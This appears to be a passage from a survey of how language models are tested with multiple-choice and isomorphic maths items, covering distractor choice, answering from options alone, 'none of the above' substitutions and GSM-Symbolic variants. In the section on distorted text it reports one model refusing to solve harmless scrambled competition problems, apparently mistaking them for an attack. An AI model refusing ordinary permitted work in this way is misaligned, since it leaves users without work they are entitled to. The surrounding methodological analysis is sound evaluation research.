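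Against that baseline, the scores with letters cover between a third and a half of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement with students, and the scores with text, 0.65 to 0.69, cover between a tenth and a fifth. The agreement is better than guessing but much weaker than one would assume from a score of 0.75 out of 1.

Liu and colleagues suggest that letters give better agreement because students, too, compare the options with one another. The order of the options could also contribute, since language models tend to favour some letters over others and the researchers do not mention shuffling the options. If students and models both favour the same positions, they will agree on some wrong answers without sharing a misconception.

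The results with text have a different weakness. The largest Qwen model got 435 questions wrong with letters and 1,323 with text, so at least two-thirds of its errors with text were on questions it answered correctly when it saw the options. Those errors probably come more from the measurement method than from any misconception.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 models 1,053 items from American tests of reading, history and economics and from English reading tests for foreign learners. To control for the position of the options, they presented each item four times, with every option once in every position, and averaged the results. They also supplied the missing baseline, an imaginary test-taker that gives the right option the same probability on every item and divides the rest equally among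 the distractors. Only a few very large models beat this baseline, and only on the easiest set of English reading items.

This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding because the two studies measure different things. Säuberli and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over the options, where *p* is the share of students who chose an option and *q* is the model's probability for it. It is 0 when the two match, and it penalises misplaced confidence heavily. In the earlier example, students' errors were 30, 20 and 15 percent. The baseline gives each distractor 21.7 percent and has a divergence of 0.03. A model that gives them 50, 10 and 5 percent correctly ranks the most common error first but has a divergence of 0.15. Models may therefore lean towards the students' most common error and still describe the students' choices worse than a baseline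 that treats all distractors alike.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) also compares models' preferred distractors with those of physics students. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that models role-playing as pupils matched real pupils' most common wrong answer on only 31 to 47 percent of mathematics items. These percentages should be compared with chance too, which is not always a third. *FoundationalASSIST* puts chance at 35.8 percent for its questions, which vary in their number of options.

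Agreement with students also has several possible causes. A model that picks 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 may be adding the numerators and adding the denominators, as some pupils do. Its training data may have included 2/5 as an example of a typical mistake, or it may tend to pick options built from the digits in the question. A tester can investigate by trying the suspected rule on new numbers. A model that follows this rule should answer 1/4 + 1/5 with 2/9 each time the tester asks. Liu and colleagues counted single choices on unrelated questions, so their results show that models and students tend to pick the same options, but not why.

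### Choosing an option without the question

A model can choose an option for reasons unrelated to the question. To find out how often this happens, researchers show the model only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four models of the time on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest difference was 33 percentage points.

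To check whether the models had memorised the tests, the researchers restored the question but put the correct answer in all four places, so that only remembering the right letter could help. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and then only slightly. They also asked a model to guess the missing question from the options and then answer its own guess. Of the 43 guessed questions that made sense and led to the right option, 42 percent meant the same as the original.

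Newer models can often pick the right answer from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance without seeing the questions. GPT-5 got 56 percent right this way on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options. Writing a chain of thought first improved accuracy significantly in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the question was present.

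The chains of thought show some very shallow choices, such as one model picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. But the models also recalled facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, and inferred what the question must have been. On ARC, their reconstructed question matched the original 83 percent of the time when they chose correctly, compared with 9 percent when they chose wrongly. Only reasoning from superficial cues and reasoning that did not support the chosen answer were associated with failure.

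Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw in a model. They could not rule out that some of the reconstructed questions came from training data, and chains of thought are imperfect evidence. Still, reconstructing a question is hardly shallow reasoning. But if a solver can find the right option on a diagnostic test without doing the mathematics in the question, however sophisticated its method, a right answer is no evidence that it can do that mathematics.

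Test writers can sometimes repair a question whose options give away the answer. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer.

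Good mathematics distractors can reveal the answer in a way that is harder to fix. Suppose an item asks for the expansion of 3(*x* + 2), which is 3*x* + 6. Typical mistakes give 3*x* + 2 (multiplying only the first term), *x* + 6 (multiplying only the second) and 3*x* − 6 (getting the sign wrong). Each distractor changes one part of the right answer and keeps the other. Three of the four options contain 3*x*, and +6 is the only ending that appears twice, so a solver can find the right answer without seeing the question by combining the most common first term with the most common ending.

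The same control helps interpret wrong answers. If a model picks the same distractor with and without the question, the choice cannot come from a misconception about the problem.

### Replacing the right option

A tester can also remove the correct option instead of the question. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", making that the right choice. They argue that a model can then no longer succeed by recognising an answer it has seen with the question, and has to reject every other option. They tested this on 13,346 questions from the public benchmark MMLU and 950 previously unpublished questions at Spanish university-entrance level, with both sets available in English and Spanish.

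All 16 models in their results lost accuracy. The average relative loss, meaning the drop divided by the original accuracy, was 57 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on the private questions. These are some of the results for MMLU in English:

| Model | Original accuracy | After the change | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
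| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models answer more from memory than by reasoning. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests another cause as well. It was right 9 percent of the time, while random guessing among four options would be right 25 percent of the time, so it must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models learn in training that "none of the others" is seldom correct.

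Removing the correct answer from the options also doesn't prevent the use of memory. Someone who remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia will notice that Canberra is missing from the list. In mathematics, a solver who works out the answer first can also notice that it is missing.

The evidence for contamination is also thin. The larger loss on the public benchmark is consistent with models having seen its questions before, but the public and private sets also differ in subject and difficulty. The researchers report larger losses in the language in which the questions were first written, where memory should help most, but their average losses are slightly larger in translation. On MMLU, the loss was 56.9 percent in the original English and 58.4 percent in Spanish. On the private set, it was 49.8 percent in the original Spanish and 50.2 percent in English.

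Some of the altered items may have had no clear answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give the example of a question asking for the term for an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct option is "a fetus", but once that is removed, another option, "an embryo", is a reasonable choice because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues judged, mostly using GPT-4o, that replacing the correct option suited about 73 percent of MMLU questions in science and mathematics and about half of those in the social sciences. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept 95 percent of the whole benchmark.

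A smaller study in medicine controlled for this. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same replacement in 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and kept the 68 that passed a clinician's check. All six models lost accuracy on those questions, even though the researchers had told them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell least, from 93 to 84 percent, and Llama 3.3 fell most, from 81 to 43 percent. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain with only 68 questions, but faulty questions cannot explain drops this large.

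### Whether "none of the above" is harder for people too

Neither of these studies gave the altered items to people. If students also do worse on them, a drop in a model's score is not by itself a sign that its original answers came from memory. Education researchers have studied "none of the above" for decades, and Tam and colleagues apply that research to models. They cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which average scores fell from 61 to 42 percent when "none of the above" was the right answer.

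That is a relative loss of 32 percent. When Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 90 to 60 percent, a relative loss of 33 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 91 to 66 percent, a relative loss of 28 percent. By this measure, the best models reacted much like the students. But the students made about one and a half times as many errors as before, while the two models made about four times as many. The students also had much lower scores to begin with, so many of them were probably unsure from the start, whereas the models failed many questions they had just answered correctly.

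The loss varied widely by subject. It was between 15 and 20 percent in mathematics and either 48 or 66 percent in business ethics (the paper gives both figures). Tam and colleagues explain that a solver can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and see that it is not listed, but has to weigh the options against each other in ethics. This suggests that the large overall averages overstate the problem for mathematics questions.

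Tam and colleagues also made "none of the above" one of the wrong options. The models then scored about as well as usual, so the phrase's presence alone does not confuse them. But a model that never picks it would show the same pattern. Wording also affected accuracy, which fell from 48 to 38 percent for GPT-4o-mini when "Answer not found" replaced "None of the above".

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. After a small Llama model had some training on such items, its accuracy rose from 29 to 58 percent when "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64 to 55 percent when the phrase was a distractor. Its accuracy on ordinary items hardly changed. The model seems mainly to have become more likely to choose the phrase, and it probably learned little about the subjects.

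People can correctly choose "none of the above" for bad reasons. A pupil who miscalculates 1/2 + 1/3 as 3/5 will choose it if 3/5 is not an option, and will receive the mark if 5/6 is not an option either. Others cross out whatever looks wrong without knowing the right answer. Models can do something similar. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions with necessary information removed, so that no answer was justified. Several models chose "none of the above" more than 85 percent of the time, but gave sound reasons in only 8 to 30 percent of cases.

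A tester can at least check whether a model chooses "none of the above" whenever it fails to work out the answer. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about conversations, checks this by also counting how often models choose "none of the above" when a listed option is right. Models made this mistake about a tenth as often as they chose the phrase correctly, so a habit of choosing it by default cannot explain their success on that benchmark.

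### Wrong choices on items that a model can solve

A model that picks a wrong option after the right one is removed may never have known the answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ruled this out by counting only questions that the model had answered correctly every time in their original form. They used ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They deleted the right option, left the other nine, and told the model to abstain if no option was valid. They also told it that it would score 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

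GPT-5 picked one of the nine wrong options on 10 percent of the questions it could reliably solve, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19 percent. The rate was 9 percent for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 46 percent for the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Kim and Jung removed questions on which another option might count as correct, which left 1,118. A few such questions may remain.

When the instructions mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31 percent of its solved questions instead of 9 percent, and GPT-5-mini on 24 percent instead of 13. Many of the errors therefore come from the usual assumption that one of the options is correct, which students also make with good reason.

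GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on about 13 percent of its solved questions, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was half a point, 1 point or 2 points. A model can reasonably choose an option in case its own calculation is wrong. With 4 points for a right answer and a 1-point penalty, choosing is worthwhile if the chance *p* that the option is right satisfies 4*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 1/5. But if models chose options for this reason, the penalty would matter, since a 2-point penalty raises the threshold to 1/3 and a half-point penalty lowers it to 1/9.

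*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes a more likely explanation in its title. A model that has worked out 5/6 but cannot find it among the options may pick the closest one. A distractor analysis would then record a misconception that the model does not have. Testers can avoid this by asking for the answer before they show any options. An answer of 2/5 written without seeing any options is much better evidence of how a model adds fractions than 2/5 picked from four choices.

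## Problems with the same structure and a different surface

A single answer to 1/2 + 1/3 doesn't reliably show how a model reasons, because 2/5 may be a slip and 5/6 may be remembered. A tester can learn more by asking the same question with other numbers, names or a different story. These isomorphic variants share a mathematical structure but differ on the surface. A solver that reasons soundly should do about equally well on all of them, while one that remembers a particular item should do worse on the others.

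### Item models

Test developers produce isomorphic variants from item models, which are templates with variables and limits on their values. LaDuca and colleagues described the method in 1986, and it became more attractive as computer-based tests began to use up questions faster than people could write them. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite estimates that a 40-question adaptive test with two sittings a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and that writing one by hand costs $1,500 to $2,500.

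In their account, a specialist starts from an existing question and marks the parts that can change. The specialist then lists the values each part may take and the rules that connect them. A computer program fills in the resulting template, which can yield hundreds or thousands of items.

*A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) gives an example from the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to graduate school. On a map, 1 centimetre represents 30 kilometres. Which is greater, the distance on the map between two cities 2,000 kilometres apart, or 60 centimetres? The map distance is greater, at 66.7 centimetres. The item model for this problem allows a scale of 30, 60 or 90, a real distance of 2,000 or 4,000, and metric or imperial units. The second quantity, here 60 centimetres, is always the map distance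 rounded down to a multiple of ten. With a scale of 90 and a distance of 4,000 kilometres, the map distance is 44.4 centimetres and the second quantity is 40.

The formula keeps the comparison close, but it also always makes the first quantity greater. This matters little for students who see one version each, but a language model that remembered the correct option from one version would get every version right.

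For fairness, developers also need the variants to be equally hard. Bejar and colleagues distinguish two ways to achieve this. In narrow areas, psychological theory may predict an item's difficulty, as in Embretson's work on pattern-completion puzzles. In broader areas such as school mathematics, developers start from questions of known difficulty, change them cautiously, and check the results on students. Bejar and colleagues had experienced staff review sample items, then gave the generated tests to students. Items from the same model performed similarly, and scores on the experimental adaptive test agreed with ordinary scores about as closely as two sittings of the ordinary test agree.

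*Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves) calls a feature incidental if changing it leaves the difficulty the same, and radical if changing it alters the difficulty. Names are usually incidental for people, while numbers may be either. Developers can learn which features are radical by testing students. *Psychometric and Cognitive Analysis as a Bias for the Design and Revision* (Graf, Peterson and colleagues, 2005) notes that good predictions of difficulty would make some of that testing unnecessary. But a feature that is incidental for students may be radical for a language model, so two items with the same structure may not be equally hard for a model.

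### One template and two variants

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a template about a cook who peels *a* pieces of food a minute and sautés *b* pieces in *t* minutes. The question is how long the cook needs to peel and sauté *n* pieces, and the answer is

time = *n*/*a* + (*n*/*b*) × *t*

The template allows values of *a* from 4 to 15, *b* from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, *t* from 5 to 20, and *n* from 60 to 200 in steps of 10. It also has two constraints, that *a* and *b* must each divide *n*. Without them, a cook might have to sauté 100 onions in batches of 30, and it would be unclear whether the last ten onions take as long as a full batch. The constraints leave 2,096 of the 20,160 possible sets of numbers. These are two of them:

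| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and food | Sophia, onions | Claire, clams |
| Peels per minute (*a*) | 10 | 12 |
| Sautés per batch (*b*) | 20 | 45 |
| Minutes per batch (*t*) | 5 | 17 |
| Pieces in total (*n*) | 60 | 180 |
| Working | 6 + 3 × 5 | 15 + 4 × 17 |
| Answer | 21 minutes | 83 minutes |

Both variants satisfy the constraints and require the same steps, but the arithmetic in B is harder. A model that solves A and fails B may have reasoned correctly but miscalculated 4 × 17.

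One safeguard is to replace each number with another that has the same number of digits. *Beyond Compression* (2026) does this for 100 problems from American mathematics competitions, with three new versions of each. Variant B breaks this rule because it changes A's 5 to 17 and 60 to 180. The rule matches difficulty only approximately, since multiplying by 17 is harder than by 20, but it removes the most obvious difference.

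### Scoring pairs

The simplest way to compare two versions of a test is to subtract one accuracy from the other. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, also counts the problems a model solved only in the original version and those it solved only in the variant. These counts distinguish a model whose results hardly change from one with many problems of each kind, in nearly equal numbers.

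Suppose a tester has 100 pairs, and the change breaks 7 and repairs 2. Accuracy falls by 5 points. The exact McNemar test asks how easily such a result could arise if the change made no difference. In that case, each of the nine pairs with differing outcomes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like nine tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at most two repairs is

(1 + 9 + 36) / 2⁹ = 46/512 ≈ 0.09

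Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, so a 5-point drop on 100 pairs is weak evidence of any effect. If there were 1,000 pairs, with 70 broken and 20 repaired, the drop would still be 5 points but would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The test ignores pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, as *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) explains when comparing kinship puzzles in familiar words with the same puzzles in invented words. The study also notes that if the second version has a longer prompt or requires the model to look up definitions, a significant result may reflect that extra work.

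Counting only the pairs where a model goes from right to wrong can make it look more sensitive to surface changes than it is. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with versions that change the names or the number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". It defines a flip as a right answer to the original followed by a wrong answer to the variant. But a model that is right 90 percent of the time, independently on each version, will flip on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent of the pairs even if names and formats make no difference to it. It will also go from wrong to right on 9 percent, which the flip rate leaves out. The models always chose the most probable next token, which makes a run repeatable, but a trivial change of wording could still change a borderline answer in either direction.

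Testing a model on several variants of each problem gives more information than testing it on one, because it helps show whether the model's errors are random or concentrated in particular problems. For example, two models could both score 90 percent on 100 problems with five variants each. One can solve every problem but makes random mistakes on a tenth of its attempts. The other solves every variant of 90 problems and fails every variant of the other ten.

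| Variants right out of five | Problems, if errors are independent slips | Problems, if mastery is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 90 |
| 4 | 33 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

The 59 comes from 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, the chance of getting five answers right when each has a 90% chance of being right. Giving credit only for a full set of right answers, as in the linear algebra quizzes of Gao and colleagues, can make random slips look like a lack of mastery. Neither pattern suggests that the originals were memorized, since the errors would then fall mainly on the variants and seldom on the originals.

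### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known use of item models on language models is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They worried that models had seen GSM8K in training, so they turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with other names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the 5,000 variants and the 100 originals. Accuracy was consistently lower on the variants, by as much as 15 percent, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

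The consistency across models is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because all the models answered the same questions. Anything that made the new questions harder would have lowered every model's score, whether or not the models had memorised the old ones. There are also so few original questions that getting one more right or wrong changes a model's score on them by a full point.

### The re-evaluation of 2026

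Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models. They left out OpenAI's four models, which are not open, and one they could not get to run. The 20 had between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

Their main concern was how to count the evidence. Fifty variants of one question are not fifty independent questions, because a model that finds the question easy will probably get most of them right. They therefore fitted a mixed model, a regression in which each question has its own level of difficulty. If *P* is the chance of a right answer, then

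log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*V* + *u*

Here *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and *u* is a random effect that raises or lowers the chance for a question and all its variants together. The coefficient *b*₁ measures whether variants are harder than originals once the regression accounts for this shared effect. To estimate the uncertainty in *b*₁, the researchers refitted the regression on 2,000 random resamples of the questions, keeping each question together with its variants.

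The drop was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. If variants made no difference to any model, the usual 5 percent threshold would produce one significant result in 20 on average, so several models probably had a real drop. The other 12 may also have been affected, since a drop of a few points can easily go undetected with 100 questions. The re-evaluation is still strong evidence against a uniform drop across models.

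Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. The share of numbers at or below a given size is lower in the variants by as much as 12 percentage points. To see whether this mattered, Długosz and colleagues calculated the load of each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. In the example above, the load is 4.8 for Variant A and 6.2 for Variant B.

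They then added this load to the regression. With the original prompt, larger numbers were associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight models. After controlling for the load, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in three of those four, or in one other model whose number effect fell just short of significance. Four of the 20 models therefore still had a significant drop that number size does not explain. The drop may still exist in the other four, because a result can also lose significance when there are too few data to separate two overlapping causes.

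### What happened under other prompts

The original prompt contains eight solved problems, followed by the one the model has to solve. For the eight models with significant drops, Długosz and colleagues rewrote those solutions in four ways. The first used different wording. The second organised each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two had the model write a Python program, with or without the same three-part structure, so that a computer would do the arithmetic.

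In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four new prompts. The three exceptions were Phi-2, Gemma-2B and Phi-3.5-mini, and in the last of these the result barely crossed the threshold, with *p* = 0.0495. The researchers offer different explanations for different models:

| Model | Behaviour | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | The drop remained with new wording but not with headings | Trouble keeping track of which number belongs to what |
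| Phi-2 | The drop remained with both prompts in words but with neither in code | Weak arithmetic |
| Llama-3-8B | The drop appeared only with the original prompt, but new wording caused many empty answers | Trouble following a format while solving a problem |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B | The drop appeared only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had little or no effect | Patterns learned from the training data |

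Only the last two seem to fit the conclusion of Mirzadeh and colleagues, and even for those the evidence is indirect. The original prompt and its examples have circulated with GSM8K for years, so they may help a model recall the original questions. Długosz and colleagues admit that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same pattern.

Another problem is that the researchers tried the new prompts only on models that had shown a significant drop with the old one. Chance probably enlarged some of those drops enough to make them significant, so we would expect some to shrink on a second test even if the new prompts had no effect. Running the new prompts on the other 12 models as well would show how often results gain or lose significance by chance.

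All 20 models are small and old by current standards. The findings correct the historical record, but they do not show how models behave now.

### Newer models on the same variants

Kutakh gave 1,000 of the variants and their originals to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. When the model wrote a chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 97.9 percent on the originals to 96.6 percent on the variants. It solved 18 problems only in the original version and 5 only in the variant, and the other 977 had the same outcome in both.

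An exact McNemar test on 18 and 5 gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, which suggests a real drop of 1.3 points. But the 1,000 variants come from 100 templates, about ten from each, so a few templates could account for most of the 18. (Kutakh reports a *p*-value of 0.096 for a different comparison, between three ways of solving the problems.) The variants were also public before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may include some of them.

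Letting the model calculate with code did not help. Accuracy fell from 97.2 to 95.5 percent when it wrote a single program, and from 96.4 to 95.0 percent when it wrote and ran code step by step. Arithmetic therefore doesn't seem to be the main difficulty for this model, though it apparently was for Phi-2.

Some of the model's errors may be faults in the test. In one problem, a flower bed is 111 feet long, the flowers are 12 inches wide, there must be 1.5 feet between plants, Pat already has 17 flowers, and each new one costs $6. The answer key gives $342, which is right if each plant and its gap take up 1.5 feet together (111/1.5 = 74 plants, and 57 × 6 = 342). With all three methods, the model kept answering about $162, which is right if each plant takes up 1 foot and each gap another 1.5 feet, leaving room for 44 plants. The model's answer fits the problem's wording better than the key's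 does, though Kutakh treats it as a failure to understand the problem.

### Changing names, words and numbers separately

GSM-Symbolic changes names and numbers at once, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) varies them separately in several languages. With new names, accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 4.7 for DeepSeek V3 and 4.0 for GPT-OSS 120B. New numbers lowered accuracy more, especially when combined with irrelevant information. With both changes, every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro lost at least 6.5 points.

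For *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) took 130 high-school-level competition problems and had two language models write four new versions of each. The new versions kept the numbers but changed the story, the wording and the letters for the unknowns. In one example, a problem about dog walkers who gain and lose dogs became one about book collectors who trade first editions. The researchers checked the 520 versions by hand and corrected some of them.

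Accuracy fell on the rewritten questions for 28 of the 34 models tested. It fell by 11.5 points for OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a very small model trained for mathematics, by 3.3 for Claude Opus, and by only 0.8 for GPT-5, and it rose by 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One original question is worth 0.8 points, so GPT-5's loss equals one question and Claude's about four. If rewriting made a few questions less clear, that could also have lowered many models' scores together.

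Keeping the same numbers when the story changes ensures that the arithmetic gets no harder, but it also leaves the answer unchanged. A model that had memorised the answer to the dog-walking problem could still give it for the book collectors if it recognised the equation. New numbers would change the answer but might make the arithmetic harder, so a tester who wants to detect memorisation needs new numbers that are about as easy to calculate with.

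Other researchers have varied the size of the change. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic and altered them in several ways, at up to five levels of severity. The score gives more weight to questions whose text changed more. These are the results for changes that leave the content of the question alone, next to ordinary accuracy on the originals:

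| Model | Originals | Reworded | Spelling errors and other noise | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 47.2% | 73.2% |

The two stronger models were barely affected. Phi-4-mini lost 25 points to noisy spelling but gained slightly from a new layout, so its weakness is in reading misspelled text. Rewording lowered all four models' scores by between 1.5 and 3.8 points. If the models had relied on remembering the exact wording of the originals, we would expect heavy rewording to lower their scores much more.

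### Stories, sentences and equations

A tester can also present the same problem as a story or as an equation. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026) uses 85 algebra problems from Mayer's 1981 classification of story problems in algebra teaching.

In one problem, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3 miles per hour. The whole trip takes six hours, and the question is how far he rode. The researchers put such problems in three forms. The story is the original problem, and the symbolic form is an equation, here *x*(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. The word-equation puts the equation into words: some number, multiplied by the sum of 1/20 and 1/3, gives 6. The researchers also made an isomorphic variant of the story, in which the speeds are 10 and 2 miles per hour and the trip takes five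 hours.

The study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. In the main condition, a model had to reply with only the final answer, as a whole number, a terminating decimal or a reduced fraction. A reply with any explanation counted as wrong. In a second condition, it had to reply with a Python program that computed the answer.

Nath and colleagues measured how often a model was right on one form of a problem and wrong on another, which they call the flip rate. They also calculated a representation gap for each model:

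gap = highest accuracy among the three forms − lowest accuracy among the three forms

When models gave only answers, they often got a problem right in one form and wrong in another, and they also did worse on the variants with new numbers. Every model had a representation gap, though its size varied considerably between models, and the average differences between forms were modest. Writing code narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others, including Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed mostly by not following the required reply format, so its failures are weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

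The gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across forms is hard to interpret because it can never be negative, so a gap of a few points may be only noise. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 85 problems in every form, and its errors are independent. Its measured accuracy on each form will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and the highest of three scores will exceed the lowest by about 5.5 points on average. This chance gap will be smaller if the same problems are hard in every form, but it will not be zero.

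The researchers' significance tests instead compare accuracy between the answer-only and code conditions. Accuracy differed for stories and equations, although the effects were small. But the reported statistics imply about 2,500 answers for each form, while 85 problems, five models and two conditions make only 850 combinations. The researchers seem to have counted about three runs of each problem as separate evidence. If those runs gave nearly identical answers, which is likely when a model always chooses the most probable token, even the larger of the two differences would not pass their corrected threshold. Długosz and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating each question as a group.

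The three forms also require different work. The story has to be turned into an equation first, while the symbolic form supplies it. The story is also ambiguous, since "how far did he go" could mean the distance one way or the whole trip. The equation gives the distance one way, 360/23 miles, which is an awkward number to produce without any working. The variant with new speeds has an easier answer, 25/3. If a model solves the equation but not the story, it may have trouble turning stories into equations, which is useful for a teacher to know. That result is not evidence that the model remembers one form and cannot reason about the other.

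### Searching for the hardest variants

Random variants measure a model's average performance, but the model may fail on a small part of a template's range that random sampling seldom reaches. Mondorf and colleagues searched for those failures. For each template, they collected a model's solutions to variants it had answered correctly. They measured how much its solution to a new variant differed from these, assuming that an unusual solution is more likely to be wrong. A search program then changed one name or number at a time and kept the variants that led to the most unusual solutions.

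On the GSM-Symbolic templates, searching for variants instead of choosing them at random roughly doubled Llama-3.2-3B's drop in performance, from 9.7 to 17.6 percent. Qwen-2.5-72B's drop rose from 2.2 to 9.0 percent, while Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3 percent even with the search. These models are well behind current ones.

A test developer would probably discard many of these variants, because the search selects them for being hard. They cannot be used to measure how much an ordinary change of names and numbers matters, and comparing them with the originals is unfair if their arithmetic is harder. They can still help test whether a method is sound over the template's whole range.

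The errors seem to have more than one cause. At moderate distances from the usual solution, models mostly made small arithmetic errors, while at large distances their reasoning was often badly wrong. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on difficult variants, its accuracy on templates it had not trained on rose from 69 to 83 percent. Memorising the test templates cannot explain this gain, so the training must have improved something more general, such as the model's arithmetic or how carefully it followed the steps.

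### Distorted text

Isomorphic variants differ from ordinary problems in scrambled text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) distorted problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, mixed two problems together word by word, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. Each prompt included instructions for undoing the distortion.

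GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. Its safety training may have caused it to treat the scrambled text as an attack. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53 and 47 percent.

Golikov and colleagues take the open models' losses as a sign that their reasoning depends on standard formatting, but the distortions also require the models to recover the problem before solving it. This is hard for language models because they read tokens, which usually span several letters. Gemini scored 99 percent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from the decoding. The researchers also capped the length of each reply and counted unfinished replies as wrong, so a model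 that used too much of its reply to decode the text could run out of room for the solution.

Students who do badly on an algebra exam printed in mirror writing may have had trouble reading the problems rather than solving them. Similarly, a model given an encoded problem may fail at the decoding rather than the mathematics. To separate the two, a tester could ask the model to write out the decoded problem first, and count only the cases in which it did so correctly.

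### Which drops point to shallow reasoning

A lower score on variants can have several causes, and each makes a different prediction about what should happen next:

| Cause of the drop | What the tester should find |
|---|---|
| Random slips | The change repairs about as many problems as it breaks, and repeating the same item also produces errors |
| Harder arithmetic | The drop shrinks when the new numbers are as easy as the old ones, or when a computer does the calculation |
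| Format | The drop depends on the prompt or layout, and many replies are empty, refused or unreadable |
| A faulty or ambiguous variant | Many models give the same "wrong" answer, and it fits a reasonable reading of the question |
| Memory of the original | The drop remains with equally easy numbers and under several prompts, and some wrong answers are the right answers to the original |

Only the last of these indicates shallow reasoning. Its most distinctive sign is that the model gives the original problem's answer to the changed problem, such as 21 minutes for Variant B. A tester can check for this with almost no extra work, because the original answers are already in the answer key.

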